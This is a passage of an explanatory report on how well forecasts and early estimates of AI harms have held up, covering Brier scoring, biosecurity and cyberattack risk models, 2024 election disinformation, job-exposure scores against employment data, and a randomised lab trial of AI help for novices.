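| Ben | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Chloe | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Average of the three forecasts | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Averaging several people's forecasts can improve accuracy, as measured by the Brier score, where lower is better. For example, if three people's forecasts of an event average 40%, and the event happens, they might score 0.41 on average, while the averaged forecast scores 0.36. If it doesn't happen, the same people score 0.21 on average and the averaged forecast scores 0.16. The averaged forecast can never score worse than the forecasters do on average. Its advantage, about 0.05 here, equals the variance of their forecasts, so a group gains more from averaging when its members disagree more.

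The Brier score also rewards honesty. If Ana believes the probability is $q$ but reports $p$, she should expect a score of $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is lowest when $p = q$. A single question is weak evidence of anyone's skill. Chloe may have been lucky, and researchers need dozens of answers to find out.

### The risk of an AI-assisted epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a study from 2025, which the Institute called the largest yet of expert views on this risk. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new probabilities for various situations. The median answers from the experts included these:

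| Situation | Probability for the year |
|---|---|
| No condition (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

The experts therefore expected the safeguards to remove almost 90% of the risk that AI had added. That is encouraging, but nobody had tested the safeguards at this scale.

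Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. The Institute then tested OpenAI's o3 model with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that it had already matched the virologists by April 2025, either before the participants made their forecasts or soon after.

Anyone who believed the conditional forecast should then have raised their estimate from 0.3% towards 1.5%, but a later survey suggests that experts didn't. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the Institute asked 77 superforecasters and experts a very similar question after o3 had passed the test. Their median answer was still 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. They may not have been the same people who made the original forecast, and some may not have heard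 about o3. But experts may also have decided, once AI had passed the test, that the test mattered less than they had thought, in which case they had originally overestimated how much the result would change their minds.

Waiting and scoring the forecasts cannot settle the matter. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the true risk is 0.3% a year, and 86% if it is 1.5%. A decade without one would therefore favour the lower figure only slightly. Favouring it by 20 to 1 would take about 250 years without an epidemic.

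### Multiplying the steps of an attack

Nuclear engineers also lacked past disasters to count. In the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, they divided a catastrophic failure into smaller events, estimated the probability of each and combined the probabilities. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace today's AI risk models partly to that work. They warn that the method suited reactors because engineers could list most of the ways a reactor might fail, whereas people can use a general-purpose AI system in far more ways than anyone can list.

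For a cyberattack, the basic calculation is:

$$\text{expected yearly damage} = N \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k \times D$$

$N$ is the number of attempts in a year, each $p$ is the probability of completing a step, and $D$ is the damage from a successful attack. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year at a three-step attack, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 of completing each step. Then 50 attempts get past the first step, 10 of those get past the second, and one succeeds. If a successful attack costs its victim $2 million, the expected damage is $2 million a year.

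Now suppose that experts lower the second probability to 0.1 and disagree about the third, with estimates from 0.1 to 0.6. The expected number of successful attacks then ranges from 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 3, so disagreement about one step makes the highest estimate six times the lowest. If the experts also think there could be 50 to 200 attempts, the expected number ranges from 0.25 to 6, and the highest estimate is 24 times the lowest.

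The probability given for each step also has to assume that the attacker has completed the earlier steps. Suppose an attack has two steps, and half of all companies have weak security and fail to stop either step, while the other half stop both. An attacker who gets past the first step has found a weak company and will always complete the second, so the attack succeeds 50% of the time. Multiplying the overall success rates of the two steps, 0.5 and 0.5, would give 25%, which is too low.

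The calculation can show where help from AI would matter. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies it to biological attacks, where some steps mainly require information and others require physical work that AI affects less. An attack can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely step. If one physical step works once in 1,000 tries, attackers would still fail at least 999 times in 1,000, even with perfect advice on every other step.

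AI can greatly increase an attack's overall chance of success and still leave that chance small. If it raises the chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, success becomes a hundred times more likely, but attackers still almost always fail. Policymakers need to know the relative increase, the resulting chance of success and the number of attempts.

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

Developers can measure how many hacking puzzles a model solves, but there is no data on how that score relates to the success of real criminals, so researchers have had to ask experts to guess.

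In their 2025 pilot, Murray and colleagues used Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They told the experts that criminals without AI would succeed at the malware step 25% of the time. They then described five puzzles, which had taken people from 7 minutes to five and a half hours, and asked for each one how often criminals would succeed if it were the hardest their AI could solve. The experts' estimates were about 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve even the hardest puzzles.

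That last range was wide largely because two groups that had held separate discussions disagreed. One group thought that many criminals had limited skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that real malware development was so messy that success at isolated puzzles was weak evidence of how much a model would help with it. Each group converged on its own view, so anyone who watched only one would have overestimated the overall agreement.

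Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood the task. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate each time, because they saw the puzzles in order of difficulty. A larger panel wouldn't resolve the argument about what we can infer about real crime from puzzles, and the researchers admit that more puzzles wouldn't either. They recommend uplift studies, experiments that measure how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it.

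*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes a much bigger project, which modeled nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by governments. The researchers divided the attacks into steps using a standard catalogue of hackers' methods, and estimated the risk without AI from police, government and industry data. Nine of the 43 experts they approached then estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of completing each step and the damage. For the model of ransomware attacks on small businesses alone, the full procedure required each expert to give 50 estimates, with a range and a reason for every one.

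The researchers combined these answers by simulation. In each run, they picked one expert at random and drew a value for every part of the model from that expert's ranges. Thousands of runs produce a spread of possible damage instead of a single figure. Using one expert per run keeps related estimates together, since someone who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed more often.

The method was too slow to repeat for the other eight models, so the researchers had a language model play five imaginary experts. For the ransomware model, they compared these with the real experts. The imaginary experts' estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Such errors multiply, so if someone puts the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage each at half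 its true value, the total will be an eighth of what it should be. The real experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the imaginary experts'.

With the AI models of late 2025, the estimated risk rose for seven of the nine kinds of attack. It fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The imaginary experts justified the decrease partly by claiming that AI could mislead attackers and slow them down, but some of it seems to come from how the experts expressed uncertainty.

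Suppose 95 of 100 attacks cost $1 million each and five cost $21 million each, for an average of $2 million. If an imaginary expert predicts that AI will raise the typical cost to $1.2 million but leaves out the rare enormous losses, the average falls to $1.2 million. The model's damage estimate would then be 40% lower, although nobody had given any reason to expect less damage. The researchers noticed that the imaginary experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original data supported. Simulated survey respondents also vary too little.

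Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their models assume that attackers can get round all of an AI company's safeguards and that defenders don't improve their security in response, so the results would be too high if either assumption were wrong. The models are more useful for working out why people disagree. A critic who thinks the total is too high can dispute the number of attackers or the estimate for a particular step, and researchers can then look for evidence about that figure.

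This approach is harder to apply to slow harms, such as falling trust in the news, that don't result from distinct attempts that succeed or fail. The multiplication also runs in one direction, so it leaves out how institutions react to a harm. Jackson and colleagues leave job losses and biased algorithms out of their research agenda, though they think some of the same methodological questions may arise with those harms.

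Cremer and Whittlestone suggest a method that can work without numbers. They worry that putting numbers on very broad questions could "communicate a false sense of certainty." In their method, experts list the developments that could lead to a harm, such as language models corrupting democratic politics, and draw arrows from each development to the ones it would make possible. A development with many arrows leading out of it is a "canary", an early warning sign that deserves close attention. Researchers can use the resulting map to decide what to measure first, though it doesn't show how much a government should spend on prevention.

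### How forecasts about AI have turned out

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted events related to AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025.

The forecasters underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across this result and three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The forecasters overestimated progress on clean hydrogen and on removing carbon dioxide from the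 air, so they weren't simply cautious about all technology.

In 2026, the Institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert on its regular AI panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasters have sometimes erred in the opposite direction, by overestimating how much AI would help people. Parry and colleagues report forecasts for a laboratory trial in which novices attempted biology tasks. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the main tasks, but only about 5% did. Superforecasters came closest, with a median of 16%, and virologists did worst, with a median of 40%. After forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Economists and machine-learning experts also expected AI to speed up the programmers in METR's first trial, but it slowed them down.

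A few cases can't establish a general rule, but the difference makes sense. A benchmark measures only capability, while a trial's results also depend on how people use the model. Forecasters who overcorrect for their errors about benchmarks could therefore exaggerate harms.

Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. If trust in the news falls by 1 percentage point a year, someone who predicts "no change" each year will always be nearly right, but will never warn that trust is on course to fall by 10 points in a decade. A good score on one-year questions may therefore be weak evidence that a forecaster can foresee slow harms.

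The median of the forecasts was about 1 standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual forecast, but even it didn't clearly beat assuming that trends would continue.

### The warnings about the 2024 elections

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum published a survey of nearly 1,500 experts, who ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. The report cited generative AI and the many upcoming elections. Later that month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary.

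Researchers can't calculate a Brier score for the ranking, because the experts didn't state probabilities and the report didn't define how much disinformation would count as the harm occurring. Researchers could only judge whether what happened resembled the warning.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from government retaliation. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made similar fakes cheaply without AI.

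Meta reported that AI content on politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election, and 11 during the European and French elections combined. They found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US presidential election.

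These counts leave out anything that nobody noticed, such as fakes in private messages or fakes good enough to pass as real. Meta also had an interest in a low number. None of this work compared voters who saw AI disinformation with similar voters who didn't, so it can't rule out an effect of a few tenths of a percentage point, which could decide a close election. The evidence counts strongly against the most dramatic prediction, that deepfakes would visibly overwhelm the elections of 2024. It is much less useful for predicting whether trust will decline over a decade or what better tools will do.

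Some researchers had predicted the outcome quite well. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in October 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that false stories were already plentiful and easy to produce, and that their influence was limited mainly because few people wanted to read them. In a risk model, this means AI was improving production, a step that was already easy.

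### Warnings that change the outcome

People who gave the warnings can argue that their warnings helped prevent harm. Within three weeks of the New Hampshire calls, US regulators ruled that the law against unsolicited robocalls also covered AI-generated voices. Twenty technology companies agreed in February 2024 to work against deceptive AI content in elections. OpenAI said that in the month before the US election, ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates.

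Suppose forecasters say that a harm has a 60% chance of happening if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it acts. If the government acts and the harm doesn't happen, the forecasters get a Brier score of 0.01 when scored on the 10%, the forecast for the case that occurred, but 0.36 when scored on the 60%, which is worse than they would have got by saying 50%. Nobody can tell whether the 60% was exactly right or far too high, because the government did act.

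If researchers counted a forecast as wrong whenever the harm was prevented, forecasters would have a reason not to warn about the harms that are easiest to prevent. But forecasters could also excuse any false alarm by claiming that their warning prevented the harm. A fair judge would check whether the response to the warning affected the cause the forecasters had named, and whether the harm occurred in places that didn't respond.

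By that standard, prevention probably explains only a small part of what happened in 2024. Anyone could still download image generators that had no content restrictions, and if Kapoor and Narayanan are right, people who wanted to deceive voters didn't need AI. Comparing American states that had laws against election deepfakes with those that didn't is less helpful here, because online content crosses state borders.

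Warnings can also contribute to the harm they describe. If people constantly hear that fakes are everywhere, they may stop believing genuine evidence. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Kamala Harris was made with AI. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit politicians can gain from such claims the "liar's dividend". Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested for it in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation gained support when the evidence was a written report, but mostly not when it was a video.

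### Whether policymakers should use the numbers

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on forecasts of how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics and observation. Neither method works for human extinction from AI, since it has never happened and nobody has a good theory of how likely it is. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check their skill at judging events this rare.

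In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. The Institute's researchers found no significant relationship between how accurate people were on short-run questions and how likely they thought long-run disasters were, so short-run accuracy did not indicate which long-run view was right.

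Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that to restrict people legitimately, a government must give them reasons they can examine, and that a number based on someone's intuition isn't such a reason. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, such as better defences against cyberattacks.

Defenders of forecasting reply that policymakers rely on probabilities even when they don't write them down. A government that leaves AI alone, for example, is betting that the risk is small. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2024 that giving a number is only a more precise way of saying something like "fairly unlikely". Murray and colleagues add that published numbers let experts see where they disagree, which vague descriptions can hide.

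Those are good reasons to write estimates down, but they don't make the estimates accurate. How much accuracy a government needs depends on the decision. In the earlier example of AI that might do $110 billion of damage, a government that could learn nothing more should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below about 9%. Forecasters' estimates ranging from 0.5% to 4% would all support adoption, even though the highest is eight times the lowest. The same eightfold spread from 3% to 24% would make the choice depend on which forecasters the government believes.

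Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is weaker for slow harms, because researchers can measure loneliness or trust in the news every year and score forecasts of them. The scores would show who predicts loneliness well, but not who knows how much of it chatbots cause. Testing that would require forecasters to predict the results of experiments before seeing them, as they did for the laboratory experiment with novices.

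## Job exposure scores compared with employment data

Job losses are a good test of early estimates of AI's harms because researchers published estimates within months of ChatGPT's launch of which jobs AI might affect, and governments and payroll companies have counted jobs ever since. Young workers in the occupations that researchers thought AI might affect have fared worse than other young workers, but economists still disagree about whether AI is the reason.

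### How to build an exposure score

An exposure score measures how many of an occupation's tasks an AI system could do or speed up. One widely used score comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, used O\*NET, a database that divides 1,016 American occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 separately judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for a task without making the result worse. A task counts as 1 if this would be possible with the language model alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise.

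If a language model alone could halve the time for 4 of an occupation's 20 tasks, and a model with extra software could do so for another 8, the occupation's exposure score is (4 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.4.

This calculation gives all tasks equal weight. In most of their results, Eloundou and colleagues gave an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its supplementary ones. With that weighting, the score would rise to about 0.47 if 10 of the 20 tasks were core, including all 4 that need no extra software and 4 of the 8 that do.

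The value of 0.5 for tasks that need extra software is a compromise, and the headline result depends heavily on it:

| Value of a task that needs extra software | Score in the example | US workers in occupations scoring about 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 19% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 49% |

The ratings of single tasks were also unreliable. GPT-4's ratings matched the human ratings on 81% of tasks when judging whether a language model alone would be enough. But each set of ratings put only about 15% of tasks in that category, so they would have matched on about 75% even if each 15% had been chosen at random. The ratings matched much more closely for whole occupations, where errors about single tasks partly cancel out.

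The human raters knew a lot about language models but less about the jobs. They mostly rated general activities without knowing which occupation each activity belonged to. One was carrying out sales and other financial transactions, which an online merchant does entirely by computer and a casino cashier does in person.

### Why exposure is not a forecast of job losses

Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. Suppose a firm employs ten translators, and AI cuts the time for each translation by 20%. Eight translators could now do the same work, but the firm might also lower its prices and attract more customers:

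| Growth in demand for translations | Translators needed |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 25% | 10 |
| 50% | 12 |

The translators' exposure score is the same in all three cases. To forecast employment, an economist would also have to predict how quickly firms adopt AI, how far prices fall and how customers respond.

These further predictions differ widely. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) contrast two of them in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Acemoglu expected AI to raise annual productivity growth by less than 0.07 percentage points over a decade.

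In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of Oxford University, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged 70 occupations by hand, and an algorithm used those judgements to estimate the risk for 702. Frey and Osborne estimated only what technology might be able to do, but many people took the result as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. Melanie Arntz and colleagues later put the American figure at 9% by considering the tasks that individual workers did instead of whole occupations.

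Ten years after Frey and Osborne's estimate, US employers had about 20 million more people on their payrolls. This growth counts against the popular reading of the estimate, but it doesn't test the estimate, because high-risk occupations could have shrunk while others grew. Frey and Osborne also gave no firm date, and the second decade after their estimate isn't over.

### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

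Three Stanford University researchers published the best-known evidence of harm, *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, in August 2025 and have updated it since. The latest version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses anonymous records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups using the exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues, then counted full-time workers of different ages in each group.

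From November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The researchers report a gap of 19%, because 89 workers for every 100 at the start is 19% less than 110. About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there was no sign of widespread job losses.

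Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a gap of 16% in their November version, but they had adjusted that figure for changes affecting whole firms, so it is not directly comparable with the 19%. Measured in the same way as the 19%, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. Young workers' rate of leaving their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. A study that counted only layoffs would have missed the harm, because the people affected never got the jobs.

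Attributing the whole gap to AI assumes that, without AI, young people's employment would have grown equally fast in more exposed jobs, such as customer service, and less exposed ones, such as cleaning. Events before ChatGPT give reason to doubt this. In the early months of the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed group rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed group. The most exposed group had lost that lead by November 2022 and has since fallen about 17 points behind. If the fall were only a reversal of the pandemic gain, it should have stopped in late 2022, but the earlier swings show that employment in the two groups can diverge considerably without AI.

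When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 points to 9. If the pandemic harmed students' education and made employers less keen to hire them, this adjustment rightly removes another cause of the decline. But if AI is particularly good at work that relies on what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The researchers therefore treat the two figures as a range.

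The gap also looks much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment grew about 13 points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed one at the ADP firms, but only about 2 points less in the American Community Survey, with a confidence interval from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. The two estimates are close in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which may explain some of the difference. Young people may also have found similar work at smaller or newer firms that the payroll sample leaves out. Either way, it would be a mistake to apply the 19% figure to the whole country.

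### Comparing firms that encourage AI with those that don't

If AI reduces hiring, we might expect the biggest reductions at firms that use it. Denmark is a good place to test this, because its statistics office can survey workers through their official digital mailboxes and link the answers to monthly records of pay and hours. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers from 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and teachers.

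They compared changes in pay and hours since ChatGPT's launch between chatbot users and non-users (difference-in-differences). They found no average effect and could rule out effects larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day or reported large productivity gains.

Young people's employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is the strongest evidence against the simplest explanation of the American findings, that firms buy AI tools and then stop hiring beginners.

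Comparing firms that encourage chatbots with firms that don't doesn't rule out every effect of AI, because AI may affect both. A marketing agency that doesn't encourage chatbots might lose clients who now write their own advertisements with ChatGPT, and hire fewer beginners. Another firm might stop hiring because it expects to adopt AI next year. The comparison would miss such equilibrium effects if they were equal in both kinds of firm.

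Daily chatbot use also differed by only about 11 percentage points between the workplaces. About 7% of workers used chatbots daily where the employer did nothing to promote them, compared with about 18% where the employer encouraged their use but did nothing more. If daily use by everyone would cut young people's employment by 10%, and the effect were proportional, an 11-point difference would cut it by only 1.1%, which would be hard to detect. The records also end in December 2024, and the American gap has widened since then.

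The survey did find changes that employment figures can't show. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking the output or writing rules for its use. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot at work, 10% had extra work because of AI, mostly from dealing with their students' use of it. Exposure scores omit this spillover because they cover only the tasks that existed when raters judged them.

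### The case for remote work

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work explains much of the decline in junior hiring. Many employers kept remote work after the pandemic, and beginners are harder to supervise and teach from a distance. The jobs that suit remote work are also largely those most exposed to AI. In the paper, rankings of occupations by these two measures had a correlation of 0.77.

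To see why this matters, suppose that remote work lowers the share of new hires who are juniors by 4 percentage points, and that AI has no effect. There are 100 equally large occupations:

| AI exposure | Remote work common | Remote work rare |
|---|---|---|
| High | 40 occupations, down 4 points | 10 occupations, no change |
| Low | 10 occupations, down 4 points | 40 occupations, no change |

The junior share falls by an average of 3.2 points in the 50 occupations with high AI exposure, and by 0.8 points in the 50 with low exposure. A researcher who ignored remote work would attribute the 2.4-point difference to AI, although AI had no effect. Comparing occupations with similar amounts of remote work would avoid this mistake, but that comparison relies on the 20 occupations where one of remote work and AI exposure is high and the other is low. Real examples include lawyers and family therapists,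 who can often work remotely but have relatively low exposure, and bank tellers and receptionists, who can rarely work remotely but have relatively high exposure.

Lambert and Schindler used résumés covering 243 million new hires, as well as 407 million job advertisements, from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They first estimated the effects of remote work and AI exposure separately, then together. These are their results for the junior share of new hires when they compared groups of jobs within firms:

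| One standard deviation more of | Change when estimated alone | Change when estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability for remote work | −1.88 points | −1.57 points |
| AI exposure | −1.59 points | −0.45 points |

The effect of remote work barely changes, while most of AI's apparent effect disappears. Lambert and Schindler also looked at employers that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022. These employers later shifted hiring and advertising away from juniors by about 0.7 to 1.2 points more than employers whose jobs were similarly exposed to AI and suited to remote work. The researchers couldn't run the same test for AI because they had no equally broad data on which employers had adopted it.

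In payroll records, by contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that adjusting for remote work reduces their estimated gap only from 18 points to 15. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in young people's share of new hires. Young workers' employment also grew more slowly in exposed occupations that people can't do from home, which is hard to explain by remote work alone.

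The teams disagree partly because they measure different things. Lambert and Schindler classify people as junior by their position and work history, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age. The junior share of hiring can also fall when firms hire as many juniors as before. If a firm that hires 40 juniors and 60 seniors a year starts hiring 80 seniors, its junior share drops from 40% to 33%. In Lambert and Schindler's data, entry-level hiring fell by 14% to 29%, depending on the country, and senior hiring rose by 5% to 21%, so both changes lowered the junior share.

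Economists also disagree about when the decline began. David Deming, an economist at Harvard University, dates it to about six months before ChatGPT's release, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Lambert and Schindler describe a clear downward break from late 2022, around the time of the release. Even the later date is only weak evidence that AI caused the decline, because few employers could have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within weeks.

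Recent graduates' difficulties may partly reflect a weak job market. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed jobs. This rise suggests a cause beyond AI, but it doesn't explain why young people's employment has grown so unevenly between exposed and less exposed occupations.

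There is good reason to think remote work caused part of the decline, and the evidence doesn't support attributing the whole 19% gap to AI. The gap's growth through mid-2026 is consistent with either cause. AI tools have spread and improved, and the effects of training beginners remotely could build up over several years.

### Scores based on actual use

Researchers can now check the early scores against what people do with AI. Anthropic publishes data on which work tasks people bring to its chatbot, Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by this use and found much the same pattern in young people's employment as with the 2023 scores. Ranking occupations by conversations with Microsoft's Copilot gave a similar pattern. This agreement is indirect evidence that the early scores picked out roughly the right occupations.

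The Danish survey provides weaker support. Humlum and Vestergaard chose occupations where, according to the scores, chatbots could save time. By late 2024, about 43% of employers in those occupations encouraged chatbot use and 6% banned it. But the survey didn't include unexposed occupations, where use might have been almost as common. Occupation explained only about 11% of the variation in whether employers encouraged chatbots. Similar firms often had quite different policies, which a single score for an occupation can't capture.

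Data on use can also separate automation, where people hand a task over to AI, from complementary use, where they work on it with AI. Claude itself classifies the conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated how employment changed with each kind of use, holding the other kind and total use constant. The table gives the change in employment associated with one standard deviation more of each:

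| Age | Automation | Complementary use | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | +1.6% | −2.9% |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | +1.0% | 0.0% |
| 41–49 | −0.8% | +2.4% | −2.0% |

Only three of these figures are statistically significant: the two declines linked to automation among people under 31, and the 2.4% increase linked to complementary use among people in their forties. Newer data on Claude's use gave similar results. The 2023 scores did not distinguish between automating an occupation's tasks and complementary use, but for young workers this distinction seems to matter more than how much people use AI.

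This is the best evidence that AI itself contributed to the decline, since it is hard to see why remote work would hurt young people mainly in occupations where AI automates tasks. But it is still a correlation, and tasks that are easy to automate may also be easy to send abroad. Claude's users also may not represent everyone who uses AI at work. The researchers also found that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states that used Claude most, but those states may also have more remote work.

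### What the scores got right, and when we found out

Eloundou and colleagues correctly expected AI to affect a wide range of office work, including well-paid jobs. Young people's employment has since weakened in the occupations they scored highly, although we don't know how much of this AI caused. Their scores could not show that the decline would be concentrated among beginners, or that employers would reduce hiring instead of laying people off. They said they were not predicting when the effects would occur, so the slow start isn't evidence against them.

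The exposure scores would have been testable if they had come with a dated forecast, such as "By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds will have grown at least 10 percentage points less in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations than in the rest." That forecast would have been correct, since the difference in the payroll data was 21 points, but this would not have shown whether AI was responsible.

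Checking the scores has taken years, even with unusually good data. Eloundou and colleagues published the scores in March 2023. Humlum and Vestergaard released their first Danish results on pay and hours, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, in 2025, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues released their first payroll results that August, 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. Lambert and Schindler published their case for remote work in May 2026, and researchers still disagree. Someone who was 22 and looking for a first job when ChatGPT launched is now about 26, too old to count as a young worker in the payroll study.

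## Experiments and staged release

Economists disagree about why young people's employment has weakened, partly because access to AI wasn't randomly assigned to firms. Before a model is widely used, a developer can still randomly choose which volunteers get access. A comparison group is easy to find then, because almost nobody has the model.

Such a trial estimates how access affects volunteers on average over the weeks it lasts. It can also compare two designs while the developer is still choosing between them, but few published trials have been run that early. The four trials below all used models that developers had already released, though one team altered its model for the experiment. Their results could influence later models, but not the decision to release the ones they tested.

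### How much AI helps novices

Researchers often use uplift studies, which compare people's performance with and without AI, to test skills that could be dangerous if misused. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of this kind in a physical laboratory.

The participants were 153 people recruited around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five biology tasks, four hours a day. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models were already publicly available, but the participants' versions lacked some of the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had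 used AI.

The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, and with so few successes it is hardly informative. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

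People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. AI may have modestly improved people's chances of success, or even slightly reduced them, but it probably didn't triple them. This analysis is weaker evidence than a planned one because the researchers added it after the trial.

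The trial was too small because almost everyone had expected more successes. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. The forecasters described earlier also overestimated the success rate with AI, and they expected 12% of people without it to succeed. For the three core tasks together, the statistical model's estimate is a 1.3-fold improvement. Detecting a rise of that size, from 6.6% to 8.7%, would take about 2,500 people in each group, all working in a laboratory for weeks.

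Researchers can learn more from a small trial by recording partial progress, which is more common than complete success. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This suggests that AI helped people get started and get further, even if few finished.

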